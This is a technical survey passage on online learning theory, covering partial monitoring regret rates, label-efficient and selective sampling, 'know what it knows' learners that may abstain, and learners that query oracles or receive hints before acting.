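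*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) shows that dynamic pricing is harder. A seller names a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts it. Suppose the possible prices are 1, 2 and 3, and every buyer would pay at least 1. To compare prices 1 and 3, the seller needs to know how many buyers have a limit of 1 and how many have a limit of 2. Both groups accept price 1 and refuse price 3, so the seller can't tell them apart by offering only those prices. It also has to offer price 2, even when it expects to lose money by doing so.

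Every finite game has one of these four growth rates. Unless one action is always best, regret is at least of order √T, so subconstant regret is impossible in this model. Lattimore proved in 2022 that with infinitely many outcomes, every exponent between 1/2 and 1 occurs in some game.

The proof took almost two decades. In 2001 Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed that a finite game has regret of at most about T^(3/4) if it is globally observable, and linear regret otherwise. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the exponent to 2/3 in 2006 and proved that no lower exponent is possible in a variant of label-efficient prediction. But they also found many games with regret of order √T and asked what distinguishes them.

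In 2011, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári identified local observability as the dividing line for random outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin then gave an algorithm for outcomes that an adversary chooses. The joint paper by Bartók and colleagues combined these results, but its theorem for adversaries left out games with duplicate actions or with actions that are best only on a border, such as asking when c is exactly 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these games and corrected a step in the earlier proofs that wrongly exchanged an expectation and a maximum.

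### When the learner can't afford information

Without the "ask" row, the spam game is hopeless. Suppose that either all messages are spam or none are. The learner sees the same signals in both cases, so it predicts "spam" equally often on average. In at least one case, it is therefore wrong in at least half of the rounds on average, while the best fixed prediction is never wrong. Its expected regret in that case is at least T/2, so no algorithm has a better worst case than tossing a coin. A learner with a budget of zero queries faces the same problem, as does an agent that never observes its payoffs and has no mentor to ask.

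Regret can also be linear when the feedback gives some information about the outcome. Bartók and colleagues describe a game with six outcomes, where one action has losses of 1 to 6 and the other has the same losses in reverse order. The learner can identify each of the first four outcomes but can't tell the fifth from the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs in 45% of rounds. If the fifth outcome occurs in the remaining rounds, the first action is better by 0.6 per round, and if the sixth does, it is worse by 0.5. The learner gets the same feedback in both cases, so its regret is linear in at least one of them.

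Even when a label counts as much as many errors, the regret bound grows more slowly than T, because the theorem holds c fixed as T grows. In practice this may not help. For two predictions, the bound 3(cT² ln 2 / 2)^(1/3) falls below T/2, the largest regret from guessing, only after about 75c rounds. If a label counts as much as 10,000 errors, this takes about 750,000 rounds. If the only informative action is itself a catastrophe, no number of rounds can justify taking it.

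Some work on hopeless games uses a less demanding definition of regret, which goes back to Rustichini (1999). Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) explain in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* that it compares the learner with an objective it could achieve given its feedback. In the spam game without queries, a learner that tosses coins meets that standard but still gets half of its predictions wrong, so this definition is of little help to someone who needs accurate predictions.

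### How large the constants are

The four classes describe only how regret grows with T, and the constants can outweigh the rates. Until 2019, the known bounds for easy games contained constants that could be arbitrarily large even for a fixed number of actions and outcomes. For most easy games, Lattimore and Szepesvári replaced them with an explicit bound of

2mK^(3/2) √(3T ln K),

where K is the number of actions and m is the largest number of different signals that any action can produce.

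The spam game with c = 1/4 has K = 3 and m = 2, so the bound for a million rounds is about 37,700. A simpler learner runs Hedge with "always ask" as a third expert and learns only from additional queries at random times. By the calculation at the start of this section, its regret is at most 3(cT² ln 3 / 2)^(1/3), or about 15,500. This bound grows faster with T, but it is the smaller of the two until T reaches about 210 million.

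*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) gives bounds whose constants are easier to interpret. In its model, the loss and the signal are both linear functions of a hidden vector, which allows infinitely many outcomes. The rates are again √T for locally observable games and T^(2/3) for those that are only globally observable. The constants measure how much the learner has to amplify its signals, and therefore their noise, to recover differences in loss.

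In one of their examples, each action reveals its own loss with weight ε plus the average loss of all K actions with weight 1 − ε. The game stays in the easy class however small ε is, but the regret is of order (1/ε)√(KT ln K), which they prove is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1, the bound is ten times that of an ordinary bandit, so the learner needs a hundred times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

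They also consider games where the learner must play certain actions to see the losses of other actions. If m′ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal every loss, the regret bound is of order (m′ ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), so needing eight times as many actions only doubles the bound. The results require a finite number of actions and don't give tight bounds for all finite partial monitoring games. How the best achievable regret depends on constants like m′ is still unknown in general.

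### Paying for inputs as well as labels

A learner may have to pay for information both before and after it predicts. *Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels* (Zolghadr, Bartók and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a medical system that can order tests for each patient, recommend a treatment, and then pay to follow up on the result. In the paper's model, an input has n features with known prices. In each round, the learner chooses which features to buy, makes a prediction, and then decides whether to buy the label.

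If labels are free, regret over T rounds is of order √T, but it can grow exponentially with the number of features, n, because the learner may have to compare every subset of them. The general bound contains a factor of √(2^n), which is about 1,000 for 20 features, so over a million rounds the bound is no better than the trivial one. For linear predictors with squared error, the learner can estimate the value of a set of features without having bought them together, and the bound falls to order √(nT), up to logarithmic factors.

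When labels have a positive price, the rate rises to T^(2/3). For linear predictors with squared error, Zolghadr and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (c_label · n)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where c_label is the price of a label. Regret therefore grows with the cube root of the price, as in the calculation for experts. The price of the features no longer affects the rate, because a learner that buys a label can also buy all the features in the same round and still lose only a constant amount.

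The higher rate depends on the choice of reference. The loss of the best predictor in hindsight includes the cost of the features it uses but not the cost of labels, since it has nothing to learn. If it also included the cost of a label in every round, it would rise by c_label · T in total, and low regret would be much easier to achieve. Zolghadr and colleagues reject that definition because it would hide the cost of learning.

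### Hard games with easy outcomes

The T^(2/3) rate describes the worst case, in which the learner can barely tell which of two actions is better. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) studies games whose outcomes are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Its algorithm estimates the loss differences between neighbouring actions, discards actions that are worse with high confidence, and limits how often it plays an action just for information. It achieves the usual rates for easy and hard games. On a hard game, its regret is only of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the distribution is far enough from the borders that make the game hard. The algorithm doesn't require advance knowledge of whether this condition holds.

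If c = 1 in the spam game and each message is spam with probability 80%, independently of the others, then by Hoeffding's inequality 77 random labels are enough to identify the more common answer with an error probability of at most one in a million. The worst-case calculation for two experts and a million rounds gives about 7,000 labels. The reduction depends on the outcomes being random, because an adversary could wait until the learner stops asking for labels and then make every message legitimate.

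## Asking only when unsure: selective sampling and learners that may say "I don't know"

Random asking uses many queries on rounds where the experts agree and the label therefore can't show which of them is better. Selective sampling sets the chance of a query in each round, usually based on how much the experts disagree or how close the learner's decision is. Against a worst-case adversary, it improves on random asking by at most a constant factor, but on easier problems it can avoid most of the queries.

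### A query rule based on disagreement

Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, look for the lowest query probability that preserves the regret bound of a learner that sees every label. They start by assuming a perfect expert and have the learner follow the majority of the surviving experts. If a fraction *a* of the survivors disagrees with the majority, the learner asks for the label with probability 1/log₂(1/*a*). The probability is 1 for an even split, 1/2 if a quarter dissent, 1/10 for one dissenter among 1,024 experts, and 0 if nobody dissents.

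The expected number of mistakes is at most log₂ N, the same bound as when the learner sees every label. When the minority is right, the learner makes a mistake. If it asks, only a fraction a of the survivors remains, which lowers the bound on future mistakes by log₂(1/a). Multiplying this by the probability of asking gives an expected reduction of exactly one, which offsets the mistake. When the majority is right, the learner makes no mistake, and a query can only shrink the set of survivors.

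Without a perfect expert, the learner uses Hedge. Let A be the share of the total weight that belongs to experts recommending the answer 1. The learner predicts 1 with probability A and then asks for the label with probability

q = min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1).

When the learner receives a label, it divides the losses by q before updating the weights, as in random asking. Castro and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, the same bound as for Hedge when it receives every label.

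The expression 4A(1 − A) comes from the variance of the experts' losses. Hedge's bound includes η/8 per round, which is enough for the largest possible variance, 1/4, when experts with half of the weight are wrong. If experts with a share x of the weight are wrong, the variance is x(1 − x), and about ηx(1 − x)/2 is enough for that round. Asking with probability q multiplies this amount by 1/q, so it stays within η/8 if q is at least 4x(1 − x). The learner doesn't know whether x is A or 1 − A, but both give the same probability. The small addition η/3 covers the error in this approximation.

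For a million rounds and a thousand experts, the best learning rate is η ≈ 0.0074, which gives these probabilities:

| Weight on the less popular answer | Probability of a query |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.2% |
| 0% | 0.25% |

The regret bound is 1,858 however many labels the learner requests. If the experts mostly agree, it may request only 100,000, and requesting that many at random would give a bound of about 5,900. But the rule doesn't limit k, which depends on the problem, so a learner that runs out of labels loses the guarantee.

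An adversary can also eliminate the saving in labels. If two experts contradict each other in every round and make about the same number of mistakes, A stays near 1/2 and the learner asks for the label in almost every round. No algorithm can avoid this while keeping regret at order √T, because the lower bound for label-efficient prediction shows that such regret requires a number of labels proportional to T.

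### Savings when one expert stands out

The rule saves labels when one expert is clearly better than the rest. Suppose that in every round, whatever has happened before, the best expert's expected loss is lower than any other expert's by at least Δ. Castro and colleagues show that the expected number of queries is then at most

(50/(ηΔ²)) ln(N ln T / η) + 3ηT + 1.

With the best learning rate, this is of order √T/Δ², up to logarithms. The first term covers the rounds in which the learner identifies the best expert. After t rounds, this expert's lead is about Δt, while the noise from dividing losses by small probabilities is at most of order √(t/η), so the lead exceeds the noise after about 1/(ηΔ²) rounds. After that, this expert has nearly all the weight, and the learner asks in only a fraction of order η of the rounds.

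The constants are large, however. For a million rounds and a thousand experts, the bound is about 411,000 labels if Δ = 0.5. If Δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T reaches about 135 million.

In simulations, the rule performed much better than this bound suggests. Castro and colleagues ran it for 50,000 rounds with 225 experts and averaged the results over 500 runs. Inputs were uniform on [0, 1], each expert was a threshold classifier, and the best threshold was 1/2. The labels were noisy, especially near the best threshold. In the harder version, the likelier label had probability 1/2 plus half the input's distance from the best threshold, so even the best expert erred 37.5% of the time. In the easier version, that probability was 1/2 plus half the square root of the distance, and the best expert erred about 26% of the time.

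The regret was slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label, but far below the worst-case bound of 368. The number of queries grew more slowly than the number of rounds and ended far below 50,000, and the easier version used fewer queries. The η/3 term alone accounts for about 490 queries.

The theorem can't explain this saving, because neighbouring thresholds have almost the same expected loss. In the harder version Δ is about 1/100,000, which makes the bound useless. The saving probably arises instead because experts with similar loss also give similar advice here. Two neighbouring thresholds disagree on only one input in 224, so the learner rarely needs to choose between them.

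The simulated curves were also compatible with the best rates known for learners that can choose which inputs to label. At those rates, ten times as many labels reduce the average regret by a factor of 10 in the harder version and 32 in the easier one, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for a learner that labels everything. Castro and colleagues have not proved that their rule achieves the better rates.

### How noise limits the saving

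With random inputs and no noise, a learner may need only about log T labels over T rounds. Suppose that inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and that the correct label is 0 below a threshold at 1/2 and 1 above it. The learner can infer the label of any input outside the gap between the largest input labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1, so it asks only when an input falls in this gap. The t-th input does so with probability about 2/t, because it must be closer to the threshold than all earlier inputs on its side. Over a million rounds, this adds up to about 27 labels, and every label the learner infers is correct.

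Noise makes this harder because a single label may be misleading. If the more likely answer has probability 1/2 + ε, the learner needs about 1/ε² labels for similar inputs to identify it. The total number of labels therefore depends on how often the learner sees inputs for which ε is small.

Awasthi, Dann and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees*, limit close calls with a standard assumption, the Mammen–Tsybakov low-noise condition. Let h(x) be the probability that the label for input x is 1. Under the condition, for every small ε, h(x) lies within ε of 1/2 with probability at most ε^α, up to a constant factor. The condition rules out nothing when α = 0. Larger values of α make close calls rarer, and in the limit α = ∞, the hard-margin case, there are none. The harder version of the simulation has α = 1 and the easier one has α = 2.

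Their learner estimates h(x) with a neural network and asks for the label when its confidence interval still includes 1/2. After k labels, the interval is about 1/√k wide, so a new input triggers a query with probability about k^(−α/2). By this rough calculation, the number of queries grows like T^(2/(2+α)). A wrong guess on one of these inputs adds at most about 1/√k to the expected regret, for a total of order T^(1/(2+α)). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are as follows.

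| α | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| ∞ | Logarithmic in T | Logarithmic in T |

A theorem by Huang, Salgia and Zhao gives the same exponent of T for classes of VC dimension d. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) reports that their learner makes a bounded expected number of misclassifications and requests about d·T^((2−2β)/(2−β))·log² T labels. Here β measures the noise on a scale from 0 to 1, and the usual conversion β = α/(1 + α) turns the exponent into 2/(2 + α). With a hard margin, β is 1 and the learner requests only about d log² T labels. For a million rounds, log² T is about 191, which raises the table's 1,000 queries for α = 2 to 191,000, even with d = 1.

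These results require random inputs. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) lets an adversary choose the inputs but still requires the labels to come from a fixed random rule in a known class. Its guarantees depend on the number of rounds in which even the best possible classifier has confidence below ε. If there are few such rounds, the learner can still ask for fewer labels, but an adversary can choose inputs that make every round one of them.

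Even without noise, an adversary can place every input in the middle of the gap where the label is still undetermined, so a learner that never guesses must ask every time. If no fixed rule generates the labels, the learner can never safely stop asking.

### Several experts and a training budget

Selective sampling can also help a learner decide which of several experts to consult. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that pass each input to one of N experts, such as medical specialists or large language models. Standard methods train the router, the component that makes this choice, by consulting every expert on every training example. The correct labels are already known in this setting, but finding out which experts would have answered correctly is expensive.

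Their algorithm starts with a set of candidate routers. For each example it picks one expert at random and consults that expert with a probability that depends on how far the remaining candidates disagree about using it. It then removes candidates whose estimated loss is clearly above the lowest. Over T examples, the expected number of queries is at most of order

θK(E*T + N√T),

up to logarithms. Here E* is the loss of the best router, θ measures how slowly the disagreement shrinks as the candidates get closer to the best router, and K depends on the shape of the loss function. If the best router has no loss, the number of queries is of order √T, and a sharper analysis lowers it to log T. Otherwise the first term grows linearly with T, as the lower bound for noisy problems would suggest.

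In experiments on ten datasets, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with about 35–40% as many queries on datasets with two classes and less than 30% on the others. Much of this saving comes from consulting at most one expert per example rather than from the disagreement rule. With two experts, this alone limits queries to 50% of the standard number, and with the 26 experts of a letter-recognition dataset, to about 4%. The experts were also artificial. Each was always right on one class and guessed at random on the others, which gives the router an unusually clear pattern to learn.

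The budget applies only to training. Once trained, the router still sends inputs to experts, and the bound doesn't limit how often.

### Abstaining on close calls

A learner that may abstain can avoid using labels to settle close calls. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) develops learners that incur a fixed loss for abstaining, slightly below that of a random guess. They need exponentially fewer labels than ordinary learners, without any low-noise condition. The number of labels needed to reduce the excess error to ε grows with log(1/ε) rather than a power of 1/ε. About log T labels are enough for an excess error of 1/T, so regret can be sublinear with a logarithmic number of queries.

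The result depends on what the learner is compared with. Suppose that the more likely answer for some input has a probability of 51% and that abstaining counts as 0.4 errors. A classifier that has to answer is wrong at least 49% of the time, so a learner that abstains does better without finding out which answer is more likely. Zhu compares the learner with the best classifier that always answers, which gives the learner an advantage on exactly the inputs that would need the most labels. In medical diagnosis, counting an abstention as 0.4 errors is reasonable if a doctor can take over the case with little effort, but not if every abstention requires a full examination.

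### Learners that must never be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the KWIK model, in which a learner may say "I don't know" but may not guess wrongly.

1. An adversary presents an input.
2. The learner predicts the answer or says "I don't know".
3. If it said "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise.

A numerical prediction must be within ε of the truth. A single wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The model assumes that some policy in the learner's class is always right. The number of "don't know" answers must stay below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

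Li and colleagues designed the model for learners whose beliefs affect what they observe. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between routes through a network. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, and the agent doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13 in total, and sees that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit these observations. Using them, the agent estimates that the top route costs 14, so it never tries that route, although its true cost is 12.

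A KWIK learner instead checks whether its observations determine a road's cost. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the observations. The features (0, 0, 1) on the top route are not a linear combination of those it has seen, so it can't determine the cost and has a reason to try the route. With n features and no noise, it outputs "I don't know" at most n times, because each time it then observes the cost of a road whose features are linearly independent of those it has seen.

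With noise, the bound for the same linear problem grows to order n³/ε⁴, up to logarithms. Even estimating the bias of a single coin to within one percentage point, with a failure probability of 5%, takes about 18,400 observations.

Without noise, a learner that has a finite class of N policies and says "I don't know" whenever those not yet ruled out disagree will again say it at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The owner doesn't know who they are but wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible guest lists but only 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

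### When certainty is exponentially expensive

For some classes, N − 1 is very large and unavoidable. One example is the earlier class of policies that answer 1 for one special input and 0 for all others, with strings of n bits as inputs. An ordinary learner that sees every label makes at most one mistake on this class, but a KWIK learner isn't allowed any. Until it finds the special input, it has to say "I don't know" for every input it hasn't seen, up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 for 20-bit strings.

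The same problem affects less artificial classes. For rules on n bits that output 1 only if certain bits are all 1, Li and colleagues show that an ordinary learner can learn with at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers. With 40 bits, this is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "don't know" answers.

The reverse conversion, from a KWIK learner to a mistake-bounded one, is easy as long as the learner still sees the answers, because it can guess wherever it would have said "I don't know". *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) therefore describes KWIK as a strict restriction of ordinary mistake-bounded learning.

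When errors are irreversible, a learner needs a guarantee like KWIK's, which rules out wrong predictions instead of making them rarer. But if the allowed number of "don't know" answers exceeds T, the learner may ask in every round. Selective sampling doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantees allow some mistakes. Safety results with few queries rely instead on local generalization, which lets a learner ask only when an input is far from those it has already asked about.

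### Trading mistakes for "don't know" answers

Allowing even one mistake can reduce the number of "don't know" answers enormously. In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed that a learner with N policies, one of them perfect, can limit itself to m mistakes and

(m + 1)·N^(1/(m+1))

"don't know" answers.

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many remaining policies disagree with the majority. If fewer than √N disagree, it follows the majority, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least √N policies, so the learner says it at most √N times before the first mistake. After a mistake, fewer than √N policies remain, and the learner can avoid further mistakes with at most √N more "I don't know" answers.

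Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, a person has to try the floors one at a time from the bottom. With two, they can take larger steps until the first one breaks. Adjusting the step size during the search lowers the bound from 2√N to about √(2N) when one mistake is allowed.

The table gives the general bound for N = 1,048,576 policies, the number in the 20-bit example.

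| Mistakes allowed | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of "don't know" answers by more than a million, while allowing the fourth reduces it by only 48. The table also shows how the guarantee weakens with a smaller budget. A learner limited to 128 "don't know" answers instead of 2,048 may make three mistakes instead of one.

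These numbers depend on the learner finding out when it has made a mistake. In this model it sees the correct answer after every round, even when it makes a prediction. The algorithm would still work without the labels that confirm its predictions, but it needs the ones that contradict them. A learner that sees only the labels it requests can repeat the same wrong prediction many times without noticing.

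The general algorithm has to count all remaining policies, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast alternative for disjunctions, which are rules that answer 1 if at least one of certain bits is 1. The learner keeps a list of undecided bits, those it doesn't yet know to be relevant or irrelevant. If the known bits don't settle the answer, it says "I don't know" when exactly one undecided bit is 1 and predicts 1 when two or more are. Each "don't know" settles one bit, and each mistake settles at least two, since all the undecided bits that were 1 must be irrelevant. So with n bits, a learner that makes M mistakes gives at most n − 2M "don't know" answers, and M is at most n/2. The usual bound without abstention is n mistakes, so this learner is better whenever a "don't know" does less harm than a mistake. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam,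 2014) later gave fast algorithms with a near-optimal trade-off between mistakes and "don't know" answers for this class.

### The exact trade-off, and its limits

The size of a class is only a rough guide to its difficulty. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the exact optimum for every class, finite or infinite, among learners that don't randomize. It extends the trees that define the Littlestone dimension. At each node, the adversary presents an input. If the learner predicts, the adversary declares the opposite answer correct. If the learner says "I don't know", the adversary reveals the answer that the tree specifies. The extended dimension for m mistakes is the largest total of mistakes and "don't know" answers that the adversary can force with such a tree from a learner that makes at most m mistakes.

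In each round, the optimal learner works out the largest total of mistakes and "don't know" answers that the adversary could still force after each of its three possible responses, and chooses the response with the smallest total. With four thresholds on a line and no mistakes allowed, the adversary can force three "don't know" answers. If the learner may make one mistake, the total falls to two, because it can say "I don't know" at the middle input, which leaves two thresholds, and then risk a guess.

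All of this assumes that the class contains a perfect policy. Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider labels that contradict the best policy up to b times. They show that for some finite classes, any learner that says "I don't know" only a finite number of times must make at least b mistakes. The adversary can wait until the learner has stopped abstaining and then present b inputs whose labels contradict the best policy. For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the minimum is b + d.

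If the number of exceptions has no limit, a bound on regret is more useful than one on mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a fixed loss to each abstention and bounds how far the learner's total loss can exceed that of a reference. If the learner saw every label, KWIK would be the special case in which a wrong prediction carries an infinite loss. With a finite loss, the learner can balance errors against abstentions, but it is no longer guaranteed never to be wrong.

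## Getting the best action before acting

The lower bound for label-efficient prediction, of order T/√k, applies when the learner acts before seeing the label. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* studies what changes when the learner can get the answer before acting. In at most k of the T rounds, the learner can ask an oracle which expert's advice is best in that round and then follow it. The paper's example is a platform such as Meta's deciding whether to flag posts as harmful. An algorithm handles most posts, and human reviewers, whose time is scarce, decide k of them.

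If the learner sees every loss afterwards, k queries lower its total regret from order √T to order T/k once k exceeds √T. With a million rounds, 10,000 queries affect only 1% of decisions but lower the regret from order 1,000 to order 100.

### How the loss splits in two

The algorithm adds random queries to Hedge.

1. Before the first round, the learner picks k of the T rounds at random.
2. In those rounds, it queries and follows the advice that the oracle names.
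3. In all other rounds, it follows Hedge.
4. After every round, it sees all the losses and updates the weights as usual.

Let p = k/T, and let L_min be the sum of the lowest loss in each round. The queries don't affect the weights, and every round is equally likely to have one, so

expected loss = (1 − p) · (Hedge's loss without queries) + p · L_min.

To turn this into regret, let G be the best expert's total loss minus L_min. If advice is either right or wrong, G is the number of rounds in which the best expert is wrong and some other expert is right. Subtracting the best expert's loss from both sides gives

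expected regret = (1 − p) · (Hedge's regret without queries) − pG.

The last term is the learner's gain in queried rounds, where the learner does better than the best expert whenever that expert is wrong and another expert is right.

Hedge's own regret also depends on G. Subtracting each round's lowest loss from every expert's loss leaves the proportions of the weights unchanged, and the best expert's total loss becomes G. If m is the average of these reduced losses under the learner's probabilities, each round multiplies the total weight by at most 1 − (η − η²)m. The usual argument then gives

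Hedge's regret ≤ ((ln N)/η + ηG) / (1 − η).

With the learning rate η = p, the factors 1 − p and 1 − η cancel, and so do the terms ηG and pG. What remains is

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/p = (T ln N)/k.

The table shows this cancellation for a million rounds, a thousand experts and 10,000 queries, so that η = p = 0.01.

| G | Regret bound for the other rounds | Gain in queried rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
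| 0 | 691 | 0 | 691 |
| 10,000 | 791 | 100 | 691 |
| 100,000 | 1,691 | 1,000 | 691 |
| 500,000 | 5,691 | 5,000 | 691 |

Queries reduce regret by a multiplicative factor because they let the learner use a higher learning rate. With a high rate, the learner finds the best expert quickly, which lowers the term (ln N)/η, but it also overreacts when that expert errs. Without queries, this overreaction normally limits η to order 1/√T. With queries, the same errors also give the learner its gains in queried rounds. With 100,000 queries, the learner can set η = 0.1, about 13 times the usual rate, and its regret is at most 69.

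For small budgets, the learner keeps the usual learning rate. Queries can't increase its regret, so the ordinary Hedge bound, 1,858 in this example, still holds. The new bound is lower once k exceeds about 3,700.

### When the learner sees losses only on queried rounds

In the second version of the model, the learner sees the losses only in the rounds where it queries, as in label-efficient prediction, but it still gets the best advice before acting.

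The algorithm again divides observed losses by p, so the term ηG in Hedge's bound becomes ηG/p. To make it cancel against the gain pG, the learner has to lower its learning rate from p to p². If k is the expected number of queries, this gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/p² = (T² ln N)/k².

The paper's bound is twice as large because it enforces a hard cap on queries. For small budgets, the rate is T/√k, the same as without advance answers. This rate equals the rate for larger budgets at k = T^(2/3).

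The next table gives both rates for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and factors that depend on N. The thresholds are √T = 1,000 and T^(2/3) = 10,000.

| Queries k | All losses seen: min(√T, T/k) | Losses seen only on queried rounds: min(T/√k, T²/k²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 3,000 | 333 | 18,257 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 33 | 1,111 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

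Above the second threshold, making ten times as many queries lowers the regret in the right-hand column by a factor of 100. If the same 100,000 labels arrived only after the learner had acted, the rate would be 3,162 instead of 100. Below the threshold, getting the labels early doesn't improve the rate, because the learner's main difficulty is finding out which expert is best.

### Why the rates can't be improved

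The usual hard case for Hedge is easy for a learner with queries. Suppose two experts' losses are independent fair coin tosses. Over a million rounds, the luckier expert's total loss ends up about 282 below the average, and this is the learner's expected regret without queries. A query lowers the expected loss in a round from 1/2 to 1/4, since the learner then incurs a loss only if both experts do, so about 1,130 queries reduce the expected regret to zero.

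The paper's lower bound instead uses two experts who are both right or both wrong in most rounds. The better expert is the only one wrong with probability q − ε, and the other is the only one wrong with probability q + ε. The learner doesn't know which expert is better.

- A query gains less than q on average compared with following the better expert, so k queries gain at most kq.
- After T rounds, the better expert leads by about 2εT, while chance alone produces differences of about √(2qT). If ε is about √(q/T), the learner can't reliably tell the experts apart.
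- Following the wrong expert adds 2ε to the regret per round, for a total of order √(qT).

The regret is therefore roughly √(qT) − kq. The adversary maximizes this by choosing q = T/(4k²), which gives a regret of T/(4k). With 10,000 queries, q is 0.25%, so the learner gains at most 25 from its queries and loses about 50 by not knowing which expert is better. If the learner sees losses only on queried rounds, ε can be as large as √(q/k), and the same calculation gives a regret of T²/(4k²).

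These are rough calculations, and the constants in the formal proof are much smaller. For two experts, a million rounds and 10,000 queries, the proven lower bound on regret is 0.04 if the learner sees all losses, compared with an upper bound of 69. The results therefore determine how regret depends on T and k, but not its size.

These bounds also rule out subconstant regret for any sublinear number of queries, because T/k then grows without limit. This remains true when losses are random, since the hard example already draws them independently from a fixed distribution. Random losses do allow a simpler algorithm, in which the learner uses all its queries in the first k rounds and then follows the expert with the lowest average loss so far. This algorithm achieves the same rate in T and k, but with a factor of N instead of ln N.

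When an adversary chooses the losses, the learner must query at unpredictable times. *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes* (Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adversary who could foresee a query would set every expert's loss to zero in that round. The query would then gain nothing, and regret over T rounds with k queries would be of order √(T − k). Querying in 500,000 of 1,000,000 rounds would lower regret only from order 1,000 to order 707.

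### Hints in online optimization

Earlier work studied advance information in online linear optimization, where the learner picks a point in a region, such as a ball, instead of an expert. The learner then sees a cost vector, and its loss is the inner product of the point and the vector. The advance information is a hint, a vector that points at least partly in the same direction as the coming cost vector, so the learner can reduce its loss by moving the opposite way. In 2017, Dekel and colleagues showed that a hint in every round lowers regret on a ball from order √T to order log T.

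Bhaskara, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, achieved the same rate with only about √T hints. For a million cost vectors of length one, their bound on regret is about 600 with an average of 20,000 perfect hints, and 4,500 without hints. They also proved that regret remains of order √T if the number of hints grows more slowly than √T.

The proof has two cases. If the cost vectors keep pointing in roughly the same direction, the best point on the ball moves only slightly from round to round, and a learner that follows it has logarithmic regret even without hints. If the directions vary, each hint gains a constant amount over the best fixed point, so about √T hints offset the usual regret. The first case depends on the ball's curved surface. With experts, a small change in total losses can change which expert is best, so √T best-action queries still leave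 a regret of order √T.

Randomness is essential here too. Bhaskara and colleagues show that a deterministic learner needs at least about T/log T hints to achieve logarithmic regret on the ball, even if every hint is perfect.

A learner that can choose its questions gains more than one that only receives hints. *Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints* (Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2022) lets the learner name two experts in every round and find out which will have the lower loss. With N experts, its regret is then of order ln N, regardless of the number of rounds. This matches the best-action rate (T ln N)/k at k = T, although the learner compares only two experts at a time. By contrast, a learner that only receives hints can still have regret of order √T, even with a hint in every round, if the region is a cube instead of a ball.

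### Oracles that make mistakes

The best-action algorithm trusts every answer. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* defends this for human reviewers but accepts that it fails if another learning algorithm supplies the answers, and leaves noisy oracles as an open problem. Di Gregorio and colleagues solve a version of it in which the learner compares two experts in at most k rounds and each answer is wrong with probability δ. The regret is of order

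min(√(T ln N), (T ln N) / (k·|1 − 2δ|)).

An error rate of 10% raises the second term by a quarter, and one of 25% doubles it. The answers are useless at 50% but useful above that, because the learner can do the opposite of the oracle's answer. The learner doesn't need to know δ, since it runs a second copy of Hedge to decide whether to follow or reverse the answers.

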